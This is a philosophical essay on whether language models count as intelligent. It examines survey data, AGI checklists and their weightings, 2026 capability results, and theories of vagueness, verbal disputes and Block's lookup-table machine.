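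The evidence about how people use words is mixed, even for animals. Hampton told people about an animal that was born to two zebras but ate a special diet and now looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third said that it was really a zebra. He also cites Barbara Malt's finding that people consider a liquid's source and use, as well as its chemistry, when deciding whether to call it water. But in a study by Lance Rips, people read about a birdlike creature that hazardous chemicals had made look like an insect. They judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton questions the design of Rips's study, and admits that some of his own participants may have thought a diet could change an animal's real nature. None of these experiments was about intelligence, and people may give hidden properties more or less weight there than they do for animals and liquids.

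Neisser could instead argue that no common cause explains why reasoning, learning and verbal skill tend to occur together in people. That is a claim about actual people, so ratings of an imaginary ideal person can't support it. Psychologists disagree about whether it is true. Sternberg reports that the most widely accepted view in 1996 put a general ability at the top of a hierarchy of narrower ones, though he thought that no single ability covers everything.

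Even if there is no common cause, intelligence could still depend on qualities inside a person. Someone who resembles the ideal intelligent person in reasoning well must be able to reason well, and that ability doesn't exist only in the minds of the people judging. A culture may choose which abilities count as intelligence without inventing them. The premise that there is no common cause therefore supports only the conclusion that intelligence isn't any *single* inner quality, which is weaker than Neisser's conclusion.

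### Using a typicality rating

Suppose a panel rates a language model and a crow as examples of an intelligent thing, and the model averages 6 out of 10 while the crow averages 8. We may infer that the panel finds the crow closer to its idea of an intelligent thing. If intelligence works like the everyday categories psychologists have studied, we may also expect people to disagree more about whether the model is intelligent than about whether the crow is.

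She can't infer that the model is 60 per cent intelligent, or that it is less intelligent than the crow. The panel may have marked it down for being unfamiliar, or up for sounding like a person. A 6 also doesn't mean that most people would call the model intelligent. Among items rated between 5 and 6 as examples of fish, some were accepted as fish by only 20 per cent of people and others by 90 per cent. She would have to ask a different group whether they count the model as intelligent, and then investigate the model itself to learn what produces its answers.

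## Scoring a language model on many criteria

A typicality rating reduces a panel's view of a language model to one number. Explaining that number requires going through the criteria one at a time. Researchers have drawn up at least two lists of criteria for this purpose, one by surveying other researchers and one by adapting a theory of human abilities.

### A survey of 303 researchers

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and related fields, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey received 303 complete and 86 partial responses. Many people quit after answering the questions about themselves, when the questions about intelligence began. The researchers suspect that even volunteers found it hard to say what they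 mean by "intelligence", though people abandon online questionnaires for many reasons.

To choose the criteria, Højer and colleagues looked for recurring ideas in Legg and Hutter's collection of seventy-odd definitions and in other literature on AI. They settled on ten and gave each a short working definition. For example, they defined reasoning as logical inference, and perception as extracting useful information from the environment and acting on it. They also asked about language understanding, creativity and consciousness, but left these three out of the main analysis because the terms had no clear definitions.

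Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of "intelligence". They also ticked the ones they thought current systems such as ChatGPT lacked.

| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
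| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

About one in seven respondents didn't tick even the most popular criterion. But the choices hardly varied with field, occupation or career stage, which is surprising given how much published definitions differ between psychologists and AI researchers. People may agree more when they choose from a list than when they write their own definitions.

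Only 29 per cent agreed that current language models are intelligent, and about 40 per cent expected future systems based on similar technology to be. About 56 per cent of students called the current models intelligent, compared with 23 per cent of senior researchers. Since both groups had chosen much the same criteria, they probably disagreed about how well the models met them, or about how fully a system must meet them to count as intelligent.

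In another question, respondents ticked which of nine kinds of thing they would call intelligent. Nearly everyone ticked human adults. Fewer ticked language models than ants, and fewer still ticked amoebas. This ranking shows only how many respondents would use the word for each thing, not that researchers think a chatbot is less intelligent than an ant. Someone could tick ants but not chatbots and still think that chatbots reason far better.

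Autonomous agents built on language models got slightly fewer ticks than ordinary chatbots. This is odd if people were applying the ten criteria, because agents do at least as well as chatbots at pursuing goals and interacting with an environment.

### Three scores from the same answers

If we count a criterion as met unless a majority of respondents found it lacking, language models score 5 out of 10. They fail on generalization, adaptability, reasoning, planning and embodiment.

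We can also weight each criterion by the share of respondents who considered it important. The ten shares add up to 661, and the shares for the five criteria that count as met add up to 79 + 74 + 63 + 55 + 45 = 316. The weighted score is 316 / 661, or 0.48. It is close to the unweighted score because the models fail the three most important criteria but also the least important one.

If we use only the three most important criteria, the models score 0 out of 3. So the same answers could support a headline that language models are halfway to intelligence or one that they have none of its main features.

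The score also depends heavily on the majority threshold, because opinion was close to evenly split on most criteria. The models would score 8 out of 10 if a criterion failed only when at least 57 per cent of respondents found it lacking, but 2 out of 10 if 40 per cent were enough.

A more basic problem is that the share of respondents who think language models have an ability doesn't measure how much of it the models have. If 60 per cent of people voted that chess is a sport, that wouldn't make it a sport to degree 0.6. Likewise, 32 per cent of respondents found problem solving lacking in language models, but this doesn't mean that the models solve 68 per cent of problems or have 68 per cent of the ability.

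An unticked box also doesn't mean that the respondent thought ChatGPT met the criterion. Forty-seven per cent didn't tick embodiment as lacking, yet they can hardly have believed that ChatGPT has a body. Some may have skipped it because they considered it irrelevant. Højer and colleagues suggest that researchers hesitate to say definitively what current systems can't do. A questionnaire with separate boxes for "has it", "lacks it" and "not sure" would avoid this problem.

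The totals also don't show which criteria each respondent ticked. Højer and colleagues attribute the sceptical verdict partly to the models' limited ability to generalize and reason. This is plausible, but about 71 per cent of respondents denied that the models are intelligent and only 59 per cent found reasoning lacking, so at least 12 per cent must have denied it without finding reasoning lacking. A cluster account predicts that the more criteria a person both cares about and finds lacking, the less likely that person is to call the models intelligent. The researchers have published the individual responses, so anyone could test this.

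### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its criteria on psychological tests rather than opinions. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To break this down into specific abilities, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of factor analysis of human test results. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into many narrow ones.

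Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten broad abilities, described tasks to test each, and gave each a maximum of 10 points. An AI system that scored all 100 points would have general intelligence by their definition. They scored two of OpenAI's models.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
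| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could retain new information, such as what a user had told it the day before.

With equal weights, speed counts for as much as reasoning. GPT-5 scored 36 out of 40 for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 11 out of 40 for speed and the three kinds of memory. Its overall score would be 90 per cent if only the first four abilities counted, and 28 per cent if only the other four did.

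The ten broad abilities have equal weights, but their components do not. Within reasoning, planning is worth 1 point and induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth 4. Within auditory processing, a natural-sounding voice is worth 3 points, three times as much as planning, which 70 per cent of the survey's respondents considered important for intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they warn that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system with that gap should count as generally intelligent. He also objects to treating intelligence as a flat checklist, with each system tested once and scored.

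The way the scores are combined is also a problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, in which a high score on one ability can make up for a zero on another. With a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5's single zero would reduce its overall score to zero. That seems too harsh, because a person whose brain injury prevents new lasting memories would also score zero, however well they reasoned and conversed.

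### The profile in late 2026

The survey answers are almost two years old, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. Newer results put several of the answers in doubt.

Reasoning is the clearest case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Earlier that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Alpöge guided the early stages of the Riemann proof, so Claude doesn't deserve all the credit. Even so, it is hard to maintain that current models lack reasoning in the survey's sense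 of logical inference.

The best evidence on generalization, adaptability and planning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. With that software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

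This is strong evidence that the model can handle new puzzles, but weaker evidence that it can handle new situations in general. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. This is a rapid improvement in achieving goals, though Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects.

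The results for robot control are even more uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts from a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

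GPT-6.2 Astra also has a serious weakness in handling facts. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it ranked second for factual knowledge, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Yet at its maximum effort setting, it guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. None of the survey's ten criteria covers this weakness, but Hendrycks and colleagues allotted 4 points to avoiding invented facts and gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero.

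| Criterion | Found it lacking, 2024–25 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 59% | Strong evidence against this answer, from the Riemann proof |
| Planning | 58% | Evidence against it in games, less in open-ended work |
| Adaptability | 55% | Evidence against it in games, less in open-ended work |
| Generalization | 54% | Evidence against it in games, less in open-ended work |
| Embodiment | 53% | Models can control robots, but most have no body of their own |
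| Knowledge acquisition | 44% | Unclear, because it depends on whether written notes count |

These answers are a poor guide to current systems, but the results don't show that the respondents were wrong about the earlier systems they were judging.

The question about notes also applies to memory. In the robot tests, each model kept only the notes and code it had written during practice. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a similar technique, feeding a model a very long record of earlier material, as a workaround that hides its lack of long-term memory. They have a point, because a person who relies on a diary after a brain injury still has a memory disorder. But the diary may be enough for an employer who cares only whether the person remembers tomorrow's meeting. Anyone scoring memory should therefore decide whether the criterion is an inner ability or a result achieved by any means.

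Suppose a scorer decides that the new results satisfy the criteria of reasoning, planning, adaptability and generalization, and leaves the other six as they were. The score rises from 5 to 9 out of 10, the weighted score from 0.48 to 0.97, and the score on the top three criteria from 0 to 3. This change is bigger than any from altering the weights, and it depends entirely on what the scorer accepts as sufficient evidence.

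The new score also combines results from several systems, so it doesn't show how well any one of them does across all the criteria. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, GPT-6 Astra played the games, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results with the robot. To score one model fairly, we would need its own results on every criterion, with the same software and effort setting.

A single model's scores can be very uneven across criteria. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

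### Counting one ability twice

Some criteria overlap so much that they count the same ability twice. In the survey, adaptability included handling novel tasks, and generalization meant handling new types of data and situations. Respondents who chose one also tended to choose the other, with a correlation of .45, the strongest between any two criteria. The correlation is between people's choices, not machines' abilities, but together with the definitions it suggests that many respondents had the same idea in mind for both.

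If we merge the two into a single criterion with a weight of 86, nine criteria remain, and all three scores improve even though the survey answers about each ability stay the same. Language models then score 5 out of 9, and their weighted score rises from 0.48 to 316 / 578, or 0.55. Knowledge acquisition moves into the top three, so the score there rises from 0 to 1 out of 3.

Embodiment and interaction with an environment overlap differently. The survey defined embodiment as being situated in a physical environment, and interaction as being embedded in a physical or virtual one. Anything that meets the embodiment criterion therefore also meets the interaction criterion, but a program in a virtual world can meet only the interaction criterion.

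Double counting also affects the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. Visual and auditory processing are worth 10 points each, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory also involve images or sounds. A model that handles only text loses all 28 points, so it can't score more than 72 per cent, whatever its other abilities. GPT-4 scored none of these points and GPT-5 scored 12, which is two-fifths of its total improvement over GPT-4.

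Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on one another, and mention that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. Testing visual memory separately makes sense for people, who can see well and still remember poorly what they see, but it adds little information about a system that can't receive images.

One way to check two criteria for double counting is to ask whether a system could meet each without the other. If nobody can describe a realistic system that meets only one, the two should usually be merged. If only one can occur alone, as with embodiment and interaction, the scorer should decide whether the stricter one deserves extra points.

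### Criteria that require a body

Only 23 per cent of the survey's respondents counted embodiment as important for intelligence, but if an unweighted list includes it, a chatbot loses as many points for lacking a body as for failing to reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not physical equipment. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory of human intelligence has sixteen broad abilities, and they excluded six that are physical or sensory.

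*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its generality score draws on the same human theory but gives half of the total weight to sensory and motor ability and the other half to the average of several kinds of reasoning. Each domain gets 0, 0.5 or 1. A system that reasons perfectly but scores 0 for sensory and motor ability gets a total of only 0.5. If a judge instead gives it 0.5 for controlling a robot moderately well, its total rises to 0.75, so one rough judgement can change the result by a quarter of the scale.

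Someone who thinks intelligence developed to control a body can defend giving movement this much weight. But the weighting needs a defence, because it settles much of the comparison between people and chatbots before anyone tests them.

It is also unclear what it means for a language model to have a body. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave several models control of robots, including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. A person has the same body throughout life, whereas the same model can control an arm one day and a four-legged robot the next. We could say that the model becomes embodied when someone connects it to a robot, or that only the combination of model and robot is embodied. The survey's definition doesn't settle this.

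Lacking a body is also different from controlling one badly. The models that failed to load the washing machine had simulated arms and hands, so their failure is evidence about their abilities. A chatbot that has never had access to a robot hasn't failed at laundry, so its profile should list the task as "not tested" instead of giving it a zero.

The same caution applies to the senses. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, yet she wrote books and graduated from college. On the test from Hendrycks and colleagues as written, she would have lost the same 28 points as a text-only model. In such cases, a low total is evidence of which channels someone can use, but very little evidence of how well they think.

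### Tests validated only on people

Most of the survey's respondents (62 per cent) believed that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. Tests of generalization had the most support, at 37 per cent.

A test is valid for a purpose if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have good evidence that their tests measure certain abilities in people. For instance, people who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others. But a large vocabulary is a sign of clear thinking in a person and not in a dictionary, and the evidence for these tests may likewise not carry over from people to machines.

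Remembering a list of twenty digits after hearing it once is impressive in a person, but a program that stores its input as text can do this without any special ability. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues give a point for quick and accurate arithmetic, and a pocket calculator would also earn that point.

Aguilera Briones distinguishes the theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from later decisions about how to adapt its tests for machines and weight the results. Critics can therefore accept the theory but question the scores. A century of data on people supports the division into broad abilities, but it doesn't show that a particular question measures the same thing in GPT-5, or that each ability should count for 10 points.

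A model's training data may also have included the questions, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing them or using new ones. This precaution deals only with memorised answers. Success on new questions may still not be evidence of other abilities, just as a calculator's success on new sums isn't evidence that it can do anything else.

To validate a test for machines, researchers would have to show that it predicts how well machines do on other tasks that need the same ability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found strong correlations between AI systems' capabilities and the amount of computing power used in their initial training. Such correlations might reflect a general ability, but they might only show that companies with more computing power improve many separate abilities at once. A more informative study would compare models with similar amounts of training to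 see whether those that do better on a planning test also manage long projects better.

Test conditions also need checking. GPT-6 Astra's result on the same games rose by 37 percentage points with different supporting software, so a score describes the model together with its software. In another experiment, ARC Prize let the model write and run its own code, which the human participants couldn't do. Aguilera Briones complains that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system has to perform without prompting. A model may plan a journey perfectly when asked but never start a plan unprompted when one is needed, and a scorer has to decide whether that deserves full marks.

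## What to say when the criteria conflict

Suppose a scorer has dealt with the problems of testing and double counting and has an accurate profile of an office assistant program. The program reasons and converses well, but it learns nothing after its release and can't cope when the office changes its filing system. If reasoning, conversing, learning and adapting are the only criteria for intelligence, the program meets half of them.

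Besides a plain yes or no, the verdict could be a degree, no answer, or an answer that nobody can know, as suggested earlier for the jumping spider. Philosophers have developed theories behind the less obvious verdicts, mostly by thinking about words like "bald" and "tall". Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists supervaluationism, the degree theory and the epistemic theory among the most popular.

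### Using several weightings at once

A weighting assigns relative importance to the criteria, and many weightings are plainly wrong for "intelligent". One that counted only conversation would exclude all crows and dogs. A weighting is admissible if it fits established use of the word as well as any rival does. People use "intelligent" loosely enough that more than one weighting passes this test.

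On the supervaluation view, "it is intelligent" is true if it holds on every admissible weighting of the criteria, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither true nor false. Kit Fine argued for the "neither" case in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). He reasoned that making a vague sentence more precise should never turn a truth into a falsehood or the reverse. But we can make a borderline sentence precise in one way that makes it true and another that makes it false, so it can't have been either before.

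Suppose there are three admissible weightings, each dividing ten points among the criteria, and a system needs six points to count as intelligent. The table compares the office program with a person whose brain injury prevents only new learning, and with a robot vacuum cleaner that adapts to new rooms but meets none of the other criteria.

| | Favours reasoning | Favours flexibility | Equal weights |
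|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Conversing | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Learning | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Adapting | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Office program** | **7** | **4** | **5** |
| **Injured person** | **8** | **7** | **7.5** |
| **Vacuum cleaner** | **1** | **3** | **2.5** |

The injured person is intelligent on all three weightings and the vacuum cleaner on none, so both cases are settled. The program is intelligent on only one, so its case is unsettled. It is still true that if the program is intelligent, so is the injured person, who meets every criterion the program meets and one more. It is also true that the program is either intelligent or not, since each weighting gives one answer or the other. Many people find it odd that an "or" statement can be true when neither half is true.

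Clear cases rule out some weightings. If learning earned five points, reasoning three and the others one each, the injured person would score only five. Nearly everyone would call that person intelligent, so this weighting should be rejected. Other weightings will be harder to judge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out, "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, so there is no sharp line between settled and unsettled questions either.

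On the degree view, the program, which meets half the criteria, is intelligent to some degree between 0 and 1, but someone has to choose the number. The weighting that favours reasoning suggests 0.7 and the one that favours flexibility suggests 0.4. Using the share of admissible weightings on which the program qualifies gives a third, but adding a slightly altered copy of the weighting that favours reasoning raises this to a half. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected that the degree view replaces one artificially sharp line with infinitely many. A defender could answer that a polygon with enough straight sides is a good model of a circle, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this comparison needs a method for calculating the degrees. The degree view also gives a different result for "either intelligent or not". In standard fuzzy logic, an "or" statement is only as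 true as the truer of its halves, so if the program is intelligent to degree 0.5, that statement is only half true.

Timothy Williamson explains why nobody can find the sharp boundary that epistemicists believe in. Suppose the boundary is at 5.5 points on the one correct weighting. A judge who called a system with 5.51 points intelligent would be right, but would have said the same at 5.49, so the judge was right by luck and didn't know. Critics can't believe that our careless use of a word could fix such an exact boundary. Epistemicists reply that much of a word's meaning is set by default rather than by anyone's decision.

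On any of these views, more tests would not settle the program's case, and a flat yes or no is hard to defend. Some philosophers disagree, and think that competent speakers may classify a borderline case either way without being at fault, much as they may write "judgment" or "judgement". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who learn of the other spelling carry on as before, but people who learn that Martha is a borderline case of "woman", because she is younger than she looks, lose confidence that she is one. I think this describes people's reactions correctly, and it suggests that they don't regard the verdict as a free choice. A company can still draw a line for a purpose, as Wittgenstein allowed, if it says so.

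### Whether anything is left to find out

Perhaps tests can't settle the question because there is nothing left to discover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, argues for something like this in *Disguised Queries* (2008). He imagines a factory worker sorting objects into two bins. "Bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped, furry, flexible and opaque, and "rubes" are red, cube-shaped, smooth, hard and translucent. The factory wants them sorted because about 98 per cent of bleggs contain vanadium, a useful metal, while rubes contain palladium.

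Then the worker finds an object that looks exactly like a blegg but contains palladium. It belongs in the rube bin because of the metal. But nearly all bleggs glow in the dark, and the ones with palladium glow just as often as the rest, so the worker should expect this one to glow. Someone who knows about the metal and the glow has nothing more to learn by asking whether the object is really a blegg. Yudkowsky thinks such a question always stands in for another, which can vary from one occasion to the next, and that otherwise nobody would have a reason to care about the answer.

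A manager who asks whether the office program is intelligent may want to know whether it can check a contract, or whether it will still work with the new filing system. The manager can find both answers in the profile.

The argument works only when the profile is complete. Until the worker switches off the lights, the word "blegg" is useful because it helps the worker guess whether an object will glow. "Intelligent" is useful in the same way for people, since an intelligent person will probably pick up a new card game quickly. The word supports weaker guesses about language models, whose abilities may not occur together as ours do. Someone who thinks intelligence has a hidden nature, as gold does, will object that a list of abilities leaves out the main thing. Yudkowsky could answer that the hidden nature should be added to the profile, as the palladium was.

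In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers offers a way to check whether people are disagreeing only about a word. He begins with a story from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means passing behind it. Once people separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

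When the meanings are hard to separate, Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and looking for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about. The new disagreement has to be part of the old one, which means roughly that agreeing on whether the new sentence is true would lead reasonable people to agree about the original. If the two sides find such a sentence, their dispute was at least partly about the world. For example, two people who disagree over whether a defendant is a murderer can still argue about whether he stabbed the victim. But most people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet would have little left to disagree about without the word "planet".

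Suppose an engineer calls a language model intelligent and a teacher denies it. We ban the word "intelligent", along with "clever", "thinks" and "understands", because otherwise they would have the same argument in other words.

| Claim about the model | Can they still disagree? |
|---|---|
| It will solve most puzzles of a new kind | Yes, and a test would decide |
| It can run a six-week project without help | Yes, and a trial would decide |
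| It copies its answers from its training data | Yes, and researchers can look for evidence |
| It has feelings | Yes, though there is no agreed test |
| People should hold it responsible for its mistakes | Yes, but this is a moral question |
| It only simulates what people do | Only if the teacher can say what the simulation lacks |
| Meeting half the criteria is enough | No, because "enough" here means enough to deserve the word |

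The engineer and the teacher should write down their predictions before any test. If he expects the model to solve 80 per cent of the new puzzles and she expects 30, they disagree about what it can do. Suppose it solves 78 per cent. If she changes her mind about the model, the dispute was at least partly about what it could do. If she says it still isn't intelligent, her objection was to something else, and he can ask her what it was. If she can't name anything, they are probably arguing about the word "intelligent".

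Real disputes are often about both the facts and the use of a word. The students and senior researchers who disagreed in the survey, for example, may have differed both about the models and about the standard for applying the word.

Chalmers thinks the hidden boundary that epistemicists posit doesn't give the two sides anything substantive to disagree about. If two people agree about a man's height and everything else relevant, their dispute over whether he is "tall" is verbal, even if a sharp boundary makes one of them right. He makes an exception for words so basic that banning them leaves no way to state the issue. If "good" were a language's only moral word, banning it would leave speakers unable to state their moral disagreements, but those disagreements would still be real. I doubt that "intelligent" is such a word, given how many substitutes the table contains.

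A verbal dispute can also be worth having. If a contract promises a bonus for building an intelligent machine, a court has to decide what "intelligent" covers. Words like "torture" express a judgement, so applying them to a case changes how people treat it, and "intelligent" does this to some extent too.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for anyone who judges intelligence by adding up criteria. A judge talks to it by typing for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list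 that start with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

Block's machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply. By "intelligent" he means roughly having thought or reason, not being brighter than someone else. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that such a system would not be intelligent.

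Nobody could build Block's machine. Block supposes, with figures he calls arbitrary, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is arguing against a claim about what "intelligent" means.

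Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a stored list. If a judge scores only what the machine types, it does very well on reasoning, planning, comprehending and conversing. Block argues that a similar list could control a robot, so it might do well on physical skill too. It would then meet a large share of the criteria and still not be intelligent, because how it works inside seems to outweigh everything else.

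A cluster theorist can reply that this judge has scored the machine wrongly, because reasoning and learning are processes, not kinds of output. The machine draws no conclusions, and its list is the same after the conversation as before, so it has learned nothing. Out of ten criteria, it might meet only the one for conversing, when it needs six. I think this is the best reply, but it makes scoring harder, because good answers are then only evidence of reasoning, and the scorer has to investigate how a system produces them.

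Another reply is to add a criterion, such as working out one's own answers, and give it so much weight that nothing can qualify without it. Block discusses a similar proposal, based on the work of the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that an intelligent system must avoid searches that grow exponentially with the length of the task. He objects that this requirement is ad hoc and that other counterexamples will require more additions. One of his counterexamples is a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It may not need an exponential search, but Block believes it isn't intelligent either. I find this case much less clear than the stored list, because an exact simulation of someone reasoning would have to reproduce every step.

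Requiring someone to work out their own answers is not ad hoc in this way, because people already expect it of each other. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and appears to play brilliantly, but he is copying each one's moves against the other. Once people notice this, they can stop calling his play intelligent without changing what the word means.

A cluster theorist could also decline to judge a machine that can't exist, arguing that established use covers only things people might meet. This reply is weak because philosophers judge the machine confidently, and the theorist ought to explain their verdict.

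Block's machine doesn't undermine Chalmers's test, because "It looks up its replies in a list" contains no banned word and people can disagree about whether it is true. The example gives us a good reason to include inner processes in the profile, but no reason to think a further question about intelligence remains once they are included.

Block also denies that an intelligent system has to work as we do. If we met Martians who traded with us and made good films, and then found that their minds worked on quite different principles, he thinks it would be chauvinism to stop calling them intelligent. He says only that the stored list lacks the "richness" that intelligence needs, and he admits that he can't say much about what that is. This makes his argument hard to apply to a real system.

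Language models are an obvious test case. Millière and Buckner set out to refute the hypothesis that a model is only a stored list. They take it seriously because networks of this kind can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no principle to learn. But they argue that models also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs. GPT-6 Astra's success at games whose rules it had to work out for itself is newer evidence against the hypothesis, because a stored list would be little help in those games.

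### The argument that current models qualify

In a February 2026 article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, argued that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. (This is not the Chen who tested six definitions.) Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, explains that they looked for breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within each).

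Their method is close to family resemblance. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that any exact threshold is arbitrary but that people recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

They then argue that many supposed requirements are not required:

- Perfection and mastery of every field, because no person has either.
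- Working like a human brain, or surpassing humans.
- A body, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.
- Autonomy, because an oracle that spoke only when someone asked it a question could still be intelligent.
- Learning from few examples, because a chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who reached the same level in one.
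- Freedom from invented facts, because people misremember things too.

The remaining evidence comes in three levels of increasing strength. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the best models had already reached the first two levels, and pointed out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

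This dispute is mainly about which weightings are admissible. If no admissible weighting gives many points to a body, autonomy or fast learning, models might qualify on all of them, and "they have general intelligence" would be settled as true. The critics mostly defend criteria that Eddy Chen and his co-authors left out.

In the comments at Daily Nous, Will Conner defends autonomy as a criterion. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and he thinks the oracle comparison simply assumes otherwise. Similarly, he suggests that the relevant criterion for bodies may be responding to feedback from one's surroundings, which Hawking did all his life. His criticism of the examples seems fair to me, though a model that tests and corrects its own code also responds to feedback.

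Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed that the article starts by describing general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Some of those tasks involve moving about. When critics demand that a general intelligence be able to do them, the article calls this biased towards humans, even though it chose humans as the standard. The article could exclude these tasks by saying that controlling muscles isn't a cognitive task, but that narrower definition would need its own defence.

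The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A large enough stored list of answers would pass a behavioural test, so he thinks that where an answer came from is relevant evidence. A glance is enough to tell that fruit in a grocery shop grew on a tree, unless we know that many people are making convincing fakes. For the same reason, he says, we can trust good answers as evidence when a person gives them unaided, but should be more careful when a computer gives them. This is sound advice about evidence, but it doesn't establish that the models lack intelligence, because closer inspection may show that they have it.

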